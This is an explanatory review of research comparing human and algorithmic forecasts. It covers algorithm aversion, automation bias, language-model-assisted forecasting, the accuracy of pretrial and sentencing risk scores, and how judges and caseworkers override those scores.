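Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey concluded in 2015 that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person who makes the same mistake, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In several of their experiments, participants predicted how well business students would do, using information from the students' applications. They chose whether a bonus for accuracy would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Participants who had first seen the model make forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had seen no forecasts,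 even when they had also seen it beat a human.

Giving up on a machine after one memorable miss is a harmful habit. Even the best forecasters miss sometimes, so an official who does this would eventually give up on every machine.

In experiments that Logg, Minson and Moore published in 2019, lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Dietvorst's team found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing only small adjustments might therefore make people more willing to use an AI forecaster without reducing accuracy much.

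In the classic experiment on automation bias (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), participants monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that alerted them to problems and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. People with the aid missed problems that it failed to flag, and some followed its recommendations even when the gauges contradicted them. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

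Automation bias removes the benefit of having two forecasters. An official who copies the machine's forecast also copies its errors, so the correlation between their errors approaches 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. The institution may still believe that a human has checked the forecast.

It is hard to correct too much trust in a machine forecast without encouraging too little, or the reverse. Frequent warnings about the machine's errors might make officials check it more carefully or ignore it. An institution can avoid much of the problem by recording the official's estimate before showing the machine's, then combining the two with fixed weights. It would still need a way to handle cases where the official really does have decisive information missing from the machine's forecast, such as an override with a written reason. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies said they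 recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies the pair observed did so effectively.

### Forecasting with help from a language model

Besides accepting or changing a language model's forecast, a forecaster can ask the model for past cases, argue with it or have it criticise a draft. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested this with 991 people, who forecast six quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate and the number of commercial flights on a given day. One group consulted a version of GPT-4 instructed to follow good forecasting practice, while a control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

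People with the better assistant had errors 24% smaller than the control group's. A third group used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. Their errors were 28% smaller, although this assistant's own forecasts were much worse, missing one answer by 471%. One question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power, strongly affected these results. Without it, the better assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

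Even a poor assistant may help people who don't know the right order of magnitude, which could explain why the biased model helped. A ministry's analysts would seldom know so little about their own subject. The comparison was also with people using a weaker model, so while it shows that the assistant improved people's forecasts, it doesn't establish that people improved on the assistant's own.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a pilot study that compared people's forecasts with those language models made alone. Students and other adults in Berkeley, California, forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They worked in teams of three, with or without one of four language models, but each person gave their own forecast. Ming then grouped the people who had used a model by how they had used it.

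| Forecasters | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who went back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

Overall, people with AI averaged a score of about 0.136, only slightly better than people without it and far worse than the models alone. Vaccaro's team found the same pattern when the AI alone outperformed people alone. People who used the model to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. According to Ming, they used the model to support their own reasoning rather than challenge it.

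The nine people who exchanged ideas with the model were nearly as accurate as the market. They explored what might prevent the expected outcome and let the model handle the data. But the groups were very small, and Ming formed them afterwards, so these nine may have been better forecasters to begin with. They scored much higher than the other AI users on curiosity and intellectual humility. The pilot therefore can't show that training others to work the same way would make them as accurate. Ming is preparing a larger trial that would assign participants to ways of working where possible.

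AI help can also affect a group's accuracy differently from that of its members, because analysts who all consult one model will tend to share its errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this as a new kind of social influence, in which many people privately consult one authoritative source. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a study in which AI advice improved individual accuracy but harmed the crowd's. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for the same effect and did not consistently find it.

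None of these experiments tested people with an outstanding forecasting record. Good Judgment argues that the best forecaster is a combination of superforecasters and AI. Combining them should beat either alone if they are about equally accurate and make different errors. But top forecasters use AI themselves, which probably makes their errors more like the machine's. A fair test would collect the superforecasters' estimates before they saw any AI forecast, then compare the combined forecast with that of the best AI system alone.

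## Do risk scores predict better than judges do?

Before a court decides how much weight to give a risk score and a judge, it needs to know how accurate each is. This affects many defendants: *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reports that about two-thirds of the American counties in a 2019 survey used a pretrial risk tool. Whether scores predict better than judges depends on which score and which judges are compared. Researchers cannot simply count each side's correct predictions, because they cannot observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

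### Mostly simple sums

The developers of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) analysed about 750,000 past cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions. They appear to have estimated its weights with logistic regression, a standard way of estimating probabilities from recorded facts, and rounded them to whole numbers so that court staff could add up the points. COMPAS, the commercial score, can draw on 137 facts about a person. Its owner publishes little about how it works, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it suggest it is close to a weighted sum.

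Most of the facts COMPAS uses seem to add little to its accuracy. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) nearly matched that accuracy with a simple equation that used only a person's age and number of previous convictions.

Modern machine learning can find patterns that a sum of risk factors misses, such as a fact that matters only for young defendants. Court data may contain few such patterns. In the studies that *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* reviews, logistic regression predicted reoffending about as well as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that complex methods help most with rich data such as images or text, while a typical risk tool uses a short list of facts about age, work and criminal history.

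### How accurate are they?

The six pretrial tools in Desmarais's review had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. For sentencing tools, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found a wider range, from 0.57 to 0.75, in independent studies of more than 500 people. Small studies and studies that the tools' developers helped write tended to report better results. But 14 of the 16 large independent studies still had a high risk of bias.

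R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* explains that researchers in this field often call an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 "good" and one of 0.71 or higher "excellent". These labels are generous, since a tool with an AUC of 0.71 still ranks a reoffender below a non-reoffender in 29% of comparisons.

Only 2 of the 36 studies in Fazel's review reported calibration. Both tested the Static-99, which estimates the risk of sexual reoffending. In one study the tool predicted 19 reoffenders for every 10 people who reoffended. In the other it predicted 13 for every 10, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out good calibration.

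In a recent New Mexico test, the PSA ranked defendants by risk moderately well. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) followed 10,872 felony cases in two judicial districts. Among defendants with the lowest PSA score for missing court, 90% made their court appearances, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest score. On the separate scale for new offences, 92% of the lowest-risk group and about 60% of the highest-risk group had no new arrests or charges before their case ended. The score clearly separates groups, but most people in the highest-risk group for new offences had no recorded offence in that period.

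The PSA is weaker on violence, the outcome that probably worries judges most. An earlier study in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, found an AUC of 0.57 for the PSA's violence flag, only slightly better than guessing. *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, from the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, reports that only 8.6% to 11% of people with the flag were rearrested on a violent charge within six months of release.

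### The outcomes that detention hides

Severson's team had to leave out defendants who stayed in custody until their cases ended, because nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. This selective-labels problem can bias the results because judges don't detain people at random, and may have good reasons for their choices that the data don't record.

Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records and therefore the same risk score. A judge notices real warning signs in 40 of them, detains those 40, and releases the other 60.

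| | Defendants | New arrests if released | Can researchers observe this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 12 (20%) | Yes |
| Detained | 40 | 20 (50%) | No |
| Everyone | 100 | 32 (32%) | No |

A researcher who assumes that detained people would behave like released people with the same record will put everyone's risk at 20%. The researcher will then expect releasing 20 of the detained defendants to lead to four new arrests, when it would lead to about ten. The researcher will also underrate the judge, whose decisions to detain will look arbitrary.

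The judge might instead have reacted to something irrelevant, such as a sullen manner. The 40 would then have had a 20% risk too, and the researcher would be right. The available data would look the same in both cases, so collecting more of it would not settle whether the researcher is right.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac accepted the assumption as a limitation when they simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed a sentencing tool's recommendations to keep people out of prison. Their simulation suggested that imprisonment would have fallen and reoffending would have risen slightly, but it would underestimate the rise if the judges had imprisoned people for reasons that the score missed.

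### Lenient and strict judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) partly got around the problem using data on bail decisions in New York City. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. Because the judges' caseloads were alike on average, the researchers could use a lenient judge's cases to see how some of the people a strict judge would have jailed behaved after release.

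An invented example shows how the comparison works. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge with a similar caseload releases 80, and 15 miss court. Researchers use an algorithm to pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 releases for jail. If 6 of those 10 missed court, only 12 of the remaining 80 did, three fewer than among the strict judge's 80. The researchers know the outcomes for all 80 in the algorithm's group because the lenient judge released them.

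Kleinberg's team trained a machine-learning model made up of many decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. They estimated that using its predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A court could not get both gains in full, so it would have to decide how much to reduce crime and how much to reduce jailing.

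The judges' errors help explain the gap. The extra people whom strict judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than being the next-riskiest after those whom lenient judges jailed. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people whose latest charge was minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model of the judges' decisions did better than the judges, just as Goldberg's models of psychologists had done better than the psychologists in 1970.

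These gains depend on several assumptions. Comparing lenient and strict judges gives no information about people whom even the most lenient judges detained, so Kleinberg's team had to try different assumptions about how much risk the judges had seen in these people that wasn't in the record. The larger the proposed cut in jailing, the more the result depends on these people.

"Crime" in these estimates is also mostly failure to appear in court, so a 24.7% reduction does not mean a quarter fewer robberies and assaults. In the simulation the algorithm makes the decisions, but judges in real courts can ignore it.

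Judges may also have had aims that the researchers did not measure. This is less of a problem for bail than for sentencing, because these judges were legally limited to predicting misconduct and did not decide punishment. They might still have wanted to keep defendants from losing their jobs or being separated from their families. But the results held when the researchers accounted for employment and marital status, so such concerns are less likely to explain the whole gap.

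Ashesh Rambachan later studied the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that using an algorithm's decisions only where judges made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. When Rambachan replaced all decisions, the result depended on how one weighed the harms of detention against those of misconduct. These findings support using an algorithm selectively more strongly than replacing judges entirely.

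None of this shows that the scores courts use are better than judges. Kleinberg's team built its model for research, using a large set of local data. The PSA is a national points table, and in Dane County it classified defendants less accurately than the judge did. The New York results show that a model could probably have forecast better than the average judge there, but another court would have to test whether its own tool does.

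### Predictions from short descriptions

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden outcomes by asking people to make predictions about defendants whose later records are already available. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and gave each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, with basic facts such as age, sex, current charge and earlier offences. Participants predicted, yes or no, whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after every answer whether it was right.

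Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that survey takers correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend 62% of the time on average. Pooling their answers for each defendant raised this to 67%, statistically the same as the 65.2% accuracy of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used by courts. Julia Dressel, one of the researchers, concluded that courts should question the entire use of such tools.

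Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and then changed its conditions. They asked 645 people for probabilities and randomly chose who would receive feedback. They also had people predict arrests for violent crime, which are much rarer, for the same Florida defendants. The table also gives the accuracy of predicting that nobody will have a new arrest.

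| | Any new arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defendants with the outcome | 48% | 11% |
| People without feedback | 62% correct | 60% correct |
| People with feedback | 64% correct | 83% correct |
| COMPAS | 65% correct | 89% correct |
| Predicting "no" for everyone | 52% correct | 89% correct |

Dressel and Farid's participants received immediate feedback, which judges seldom get. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this is probably why the participants did well. Lin's results support this explanation only in part. On the original task, people without feedback did only two points worse. Feedback made a large difference when the outcome was rare, because people without it greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare the outcome was.

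Since COMPAS's 89% was no better than predicting "no" for everyone, Lin's team also measured how well people and tools ranked defendants by risk. For this they used two groups of people scored with the LSI-R, a widely used tool that covers factors such as employment and drug use.

Participants who saw only a few basic facts ranked people about as well as the statistical models did. Other participants saw descriptions covering ten LSI-R risk factors. The extra facts neither confused them nor helped them much, but the models improved. In the larger group, with nearly 2,000 people on probation, the half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned to custody, compared with 50% expected by chance. The share was 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the researchers' own model. In the smaller group, the LSI-R had a modest advantage, with 62% against 57% for participants.

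Scientific American reported that the earlier study's researchers contested Lin's results, but both sides agreed that neither people nor algorithms come close to predicting perfectly. The two experiments are more compatible than the dispute suggests. People can match a formula when a few obvious facts contain most of the useful information and the outcome is about as likely as not, but they fall behind when the outcome is rare or they have many facts to combine.

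Both experiments tested lay people, so they are only indirect evidence about judges. Judges have experience, but they also work with police reports, arguments and victims' statements that may distract them. Every fact in Lin's longer descriptions was relevant to the prediction, which probably made the task easier than a judge's.

### What judges see

APPR lists information that judges typically have besides the PSA, including the strength of the evidence, family relationships, housing, and mental health and drug problems. Any of these could improve a forecast, but judges do not necessarily use them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail in which a rule using only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. An older study found that judges who said they considered many facts relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

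Some judges seem to use the extra information well. Angelova and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. The researchers then collected details from case reports that the algorithm did not have. The more accurate judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less accurate judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. With so few judges, the findings about specific cues may not be reliable, but the comparison suggests that some judges are better than others at picking out the facts that matter.

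Judges in Utah make the first bail decision from a file, without meeting the defendant, which gives researchers a rare chance to study this question. Imai and colleagues obtained the materials the judges had, including the arresting officer's sworn account. In cases where judges did not receive the PSA but it would have recommended release without bail, 9.8% of the people judges released without bail had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 14.0% of those who had to post cash bail. Where the PSA would have recommended against release without bail, the figures were 17.4% and 23.1%.

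The judges' decisions may therefore have contained information that the PSA's recommendation lacked. The evidence is weak, because cash bail can change what people do, and time in jail leaves less opportunity for a new arrest. The judges were also much harsher than the PSA. They required cash bail in about four-fifths of the cases where the PSA would have recommended release without cash bail. They may have expected more crime, or they may have been less willing to risk the same amount.

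If the useful facts are in a written file, a language model could in principle extract them. Imai's team used a language model to turn the officers' accounts into data for its analysis. A judge would then have less private information, although facts nobody has written down can still come out in a live hearing.

### How predictable is one person's life?

The weak performance of court tools might reflect poor data or crude methods. The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether richer data and better methods could predict other life outcomes well. It used data from a study that had followed several thousand American children since birth and recorded thousands of facts about each family. The organisers asked research teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family would face eviction. They withheld part of the outcome data and used it to score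 the predictions.

The 160 teams used methods ranging from small models based on social theory to machine learning with thousands of variables. The organisers, led by the sociologist Matthew Salganik, reported in 2020 that the best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables. On a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction, the best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

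A score of 0.05 is very low. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, reports that about 6% of the families in the teams' training data had faced eviction. Giving every family a 6% chance produces a Brier score of about 0.056, and a 5% improvement lowers that only to about 0.054. The paper cautions that scores on this scale are hard to compare between outcomes with different frequencies, so the eviction result does not mean that eviction is exactly as predictable as job loss.

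In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the study to find out why the predictions failed. They argue that the sources of unpredictability they found may apply broadly. Some of the difficulty is unavoidable, because a survey at age 9 cannot record a job offer or a death in the family three years later.

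The Challenge suggests a ceiling on prediction but doesn't prove one. It used a few thousand families and the methods of its time, and different data might support better forecasts. Missing court in the next few months may also be easier to predict than school grades six years ahead. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a court can gain much accuracy by replacing a points table with a complex model that uses similar records. The result also applies to human forecasters, since a caseworker can't foresee chance events either.

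### Arrests and crimes

Most of these studies measure reoffending by new arrests, charges or convictions. The police never learn about many crimes, and they sometimes arrest people who have committed no crime. A tool may therefore predict arrests better than it predicts crime.

Suppose 30% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a fifth of those in the second, and make no mistaken arrests, so the arrest rates are 15% and 6%. A score that reflects these rates will look perfectly calibrated against arrests, but it will rate defendants in the first neighbourhood as two and a half times as risky as those in the second, even though both groups offend at the same rate. It will also understate the risk of crime in both neighbourhoods.

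Adding more cases from the same police force would not correct the error. Desmarais and colleagues note that critics object to pretrial tools because the underlying data may reflect policing that targets people of colour. If so, a test that finds equal error rates by race could still miss bias in the arrests. The problem also affects comparisons with judges, because a judge who correctly identified someone as a likely offender would be marked wrong if the police never caught that person.

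Counting convictions instead of arrests would exclude some mistaken arrests, but would add the effects of prosecutors' choices. Severson and colleagues note that prosecutors in different jurisdictions differ in which charges they file and how soon they drop them. A tool may then seem more accurate in one county than another partly because the counties' prosecutors handle charges differently.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed court dates, because these depend less on police resources. This makes Kleinberg's results stronger, since they rest mainly on failure to appear. But court records are incomplete too. The Utah trial counts a failure to appear when the court issues a warrant after a missed date, and that record alone does not show whether the defendant fled or could not get a lift to court.

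## What happens when officials are given a risk score and may override it?

Judges and caseworkers who receive a risk score almost always keep the final decision, so the score can help only by changing some of their decisions. In courts, scores have so far had modest effects at most, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Officials often override scores, and the evidence on whether those overrides do harm varies from place to place.

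### The Dane County trial

The strongest evidence on what a score adds comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judges in a randomly chosen half of the county's first hearings received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and a recommendation based on it, either to release the person without bail or to require cash bail. In the other half, judges received neither. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases.

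| Recommendation and decision | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured release without bail | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| PSA favoured bail, judge released | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA favoured release, judge required bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both favoured bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Judges who could not see the recommendation disagreed with it in about 30% of cases, compared with about 25% for those who could, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. Both groups required bail about equally often, in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it. The score therefore seems to have changed who had to post bail, but not how many people did.

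Ben-Michael's team found that judges made mistakes at about the same rate with or without the PSA. The team counted release without bail as a mistake if the person then missed court or was arrested again, and bail as a mistake if neither would have happened without it.

That analysis used interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports similar final results. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence, judges released 45% without bail when they had the PSA and 58% when they did not. Most of the difference came from extra bail orders of $500 or less. Yet 28% of all defendants in the PSA group were accused of a new offence before their cases ended, against 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not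 differ significantly either.

Danser's team offers two likely explanations. The first is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where those with high and low scores missed court at fairly similar rates. The second is that bail had little effect on behaviour, since the team estimates that only about 5% of arrested people would behave well under one bail decision and badly under another. If so, even a perfect forecast could not have prevented much crime through bail. But it could still have spared many people a needless payment or time in jail, so the second explanation cannot account for the whole result.

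### How two groups can test three systems

The trial compared judges with and without the PSA. Ben-Michael's team also wanted to know what would happen if a court followed the PSA's recommendation every time, but no group in the trial did this. The court also never learned how people who had to post bail would have behaved if released without bail, which is the selective-labels problem.

Random assignment solves the problem for the two systems that the county did run. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released without bail. If judges release ten more of these people without bail in one group than in the other, they also impose ten fewer needless bail orders in that group. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in mistakes between the groups without knowing how many mistakes judges made in either.

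The researchers can test the PSA alone by looking only at cases where it disagreed with the judge. When the judge was not shown the PSA, there were 195 cases in which its recommendation favoured bail but the judge released the person. The researchers know from court records how those people behaved. In another 89 cases, the judge required bail but the recommendation favoured release. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved without bail, but the researchers can calculate the best and worst possible results.

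Suppose that 15 of the 195 people had a new violent arrest. The PSA would have been right about those 15 and wrong about the other 180. Even if it were right about all 89 unknown cases, it would have made 76 more mistakes than the judge. The team used a more refined version of this calculation that also includes data from the group with the PSA.

Following the PSA every time would have led to significantly more needless bail orders than the judges imposed. When the team counted only violent arrests as misconduct, the PSA also made significantly more mistakes overall. Whether the judges were preferable depended on how one weighed the two kinds of mistake. For missed court dates, the judges were clearly better if a needless bail order was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. With less weight on needless bail, the result was inconclusive. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any weight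 the team tried.

The language model Llama 3 also did worse than the judges when researchers gave it the facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and bail. Like the PSA, it would have imposed many more needless bail orders than the judges did. But the researchers gave it none of the other material available at a hearing, so the result is weak evidence about how a current model would do with the whole case file.

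The comparison also mixes forecasting with policy. The county's framework for turning scores into recommendations called for bail in about 36% of cases, while the judges required it in 25%. When misconduct is rare, a stricter decision maker will usually make more mistakes. About 5% of the defendants had a new violent arrest, so a judge who never required bail would have been wrong in about 5% of cases. The PSA might have done much better with a higher cut-off for recommending bail.

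The trial tested one tool in one county. The judges saw the PSA in half of their hearings, so they may have learned how it works and applied some of its logic in the other half. That would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was. Ben-Michael's team used only first-arrest cases to make this less likely.

The team also looked for the cases in which the PSA was most useful, and found a benefit only in cases where people had fairly high scores and a flag for violence. Showing judges the PSA in just those cases would have reduced their rate of mistakes by about one percentage point.

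### When judges overrule the algorithm

A fairer test of judges' predictions compares them with those of an equally strict algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) makes this comparison using 37,855 bail cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city gives its 62 bail judges a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

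Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again. The researchers compare this with what would have happened if the judge had released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If only 12 of those would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate. Because the comparison uses the judge's own release rate, a judge who departs from the recommendations only because she prefers to release more people will do exactly as well as the algorithm.

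The judge detained some of those 80 people, so nobody saw how they would have behaved if released. Like Kleinberg's team in New York, Angelova's team estimated this from the results of more lenient judges. It also used the trend across all the judges to estimate how the whole low-scoring group would have behaved.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The result held when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, and when they gave more weight to serious crimes. In estimates that relied less on extrapolation, at least 87% of judges did worse.

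Angelova's team also estimates that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. This estimate is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 97%. It depends on another estimate, that 14.7% of all defendants would have got into trouble if the judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those they did release. That would mean the people they jailed were, on average, less likely to get into trouble than the people they released. But the 14.7% figure could easily be wrong by two percentage points, enough to reverse that conclusion.

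These findings seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where judges did better than the PSA. This is partly because Angelova's team compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, so the algorithm could not do worse by being stricter. The city they studied had also built its tool from local cases and updated it several times, and the tool was almost as accurate as a more complex machine-learning model. The judges had little to add because they generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Judges who hear arguments and question people may do better.

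### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges in the city beat the algorithm. Angelova's team compared the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with the rest. The two groups overrode it about equally often. Years of experience, gender, race, party and a law degree were not significantly related to which group a judge was in, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group.

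Both groups of judges used the facts in the score in nearly the same way. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts, much as Lewis Goldberg had modelled psychologists' judgments in 1970. The two models were about equally accurate, and both were slightly worse than the city's algorithm. But the better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. Apparently the better judges learned something useful from facts outside the score, while those facts mostly added noise to the others' decisions.

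The worse judges were also more likely to react to irrelevant events. When a defendant on pretrial release is arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime, a judge learns almost nothing about the defendants in unrelated cases. Yet the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts after such an arrest, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

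In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug problems and a defendant's finances when deciding on money bail, while the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The better judges also relied less on money bail and more on conditions such as supervision or drug treatment. These conditions may prevent misconduct, so better prediction may not explain all of the better judges' success.

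### Aims that the score leaves out

An override may look like a bad prediction when the official is pursuing a different aim. The law limited the bail judges in Angelova's study to considering the risk of misconduct, but judges who sentence people can also consider blame, punishment and rehabilitation.

In 2002, Virginia began to use a risk score statewide for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom its guidelines would normally recommend jail or prison. The state wanted to divert the lowest-risk quarter to probation or another lighter sentence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just on either side of the cut-off, who were similar except for the recommendation. Those who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

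The score clearly influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones, so total imprisonment stayed about the same. If the judges had moved prison time to the people most likely to reoffend, reoffending should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it fell, and they again reported no detectable gain in public safety in the version published five years later (Stevenson and Doleac 2024).

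Age explains part of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them higher scores. But judges have long been more lenient with young defendants because they consider them less to blame. After Virginia introduced the tool, the chance of imprisonment for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points compared with older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

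A judge who gives a 20-year-old with a high score a light sentence may understand the risk and accept it. Stevenson and Doleac therefore suspect that earlier studies, including the New York bail simulation by Kleinberg's team, overestimated how often judges mispredict risk. Virginia's judges may still have been wrong to be lenient, but the court can't tell whether an override was a mistake until it decides whether youth should reduce a sentence.

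The tool was also weak. In an appendix to the study, Stevenson and Doleac report an AUC of 0.579, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their own machine-learning model, which used many more facts about each person, reached only 0.591. Both figures are low partly because everyone who received a score had committed a similar kind of offence, which makes them hard to rank by risk. Even so, judges who ignored the score lost little information.

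### Overrides and race

In 2011, Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions (The Intercept, 2020). The same reform made release without cash bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges were more likely to override this default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the default more often. Both patterns widened the statewide gap between Black and white defendants in release without cash bail.

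Albright could not observe everything the judges knew, so some of the difference might reflect facts missing from the data. But Stevenson and Doleac found a similar difference in Virginia, where Black defendants received sentences about 13% longer than other defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, even after the researchers allowed for differences between judges. Racial disparities did not clearly change statewide when Virginia introduced the tool, but they grew in the courts that responded to it most.

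Overrides can also reduce racial disparities. In the city Angelova studied, about a third of the judges released white and non-white defendants with the same risk at more similar rates than the algorithm would have. The judges who made more accurate overrides also tended to make fairer ones. A court may therefore be able to improve both accuracy and fairness by reducing overrides that rest on irrelevant facts.

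### Screening calls about children

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses the county's records about a family to produce a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years. The county investigates the highest-scoring reports by default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to override that default.

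A technical fault once caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores, compared them with the workers' decisions, and reported in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers knew what the caller had said, which the tool does not take into account, and this probably helped them notice the errors. Automation bias is therefore not inevitable, although recognising a faulty score is easier than improving on a sound one.

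In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of the hotline's decisions. If the county had followed the tool alone, the difference between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. Workers told the researchers that they looked at the family's whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limits.

A smaller gap doesn't show that the workers chose the right families. The tool predicts whether the county will remove a child from home within two years, and removal is itself an official decision and an imperfect measure of harm. A worker who overrides a high score because the child seems safe today may also be judging immediate danger rather than risk over two years.

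### Blame and habit

Officials also have to consider how others will react to their mistakes. A judge may face public anger for releasing someone who then commits a serious crime, but nobody can observe the mistake when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation can change how judges weigh these risks, because they can put some of the blame on the tool.

Albright tested this idea in a later paper on Kentucky, using a period when judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. The judges therefore could not have been responding only to new information about risk. Albright argues that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging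 to the judge.

The same protection might explain an odd result in Virginia. The state introduced a separate score for sex offenders, which could only raise the maximum sentence the guidelines allowed. Sentences for rape nevertheless became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected lenient judges from political criticism, although they did not test this directly.

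Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before an election, bail judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so greater agreement with a score is not a reliable sign of better decisions.

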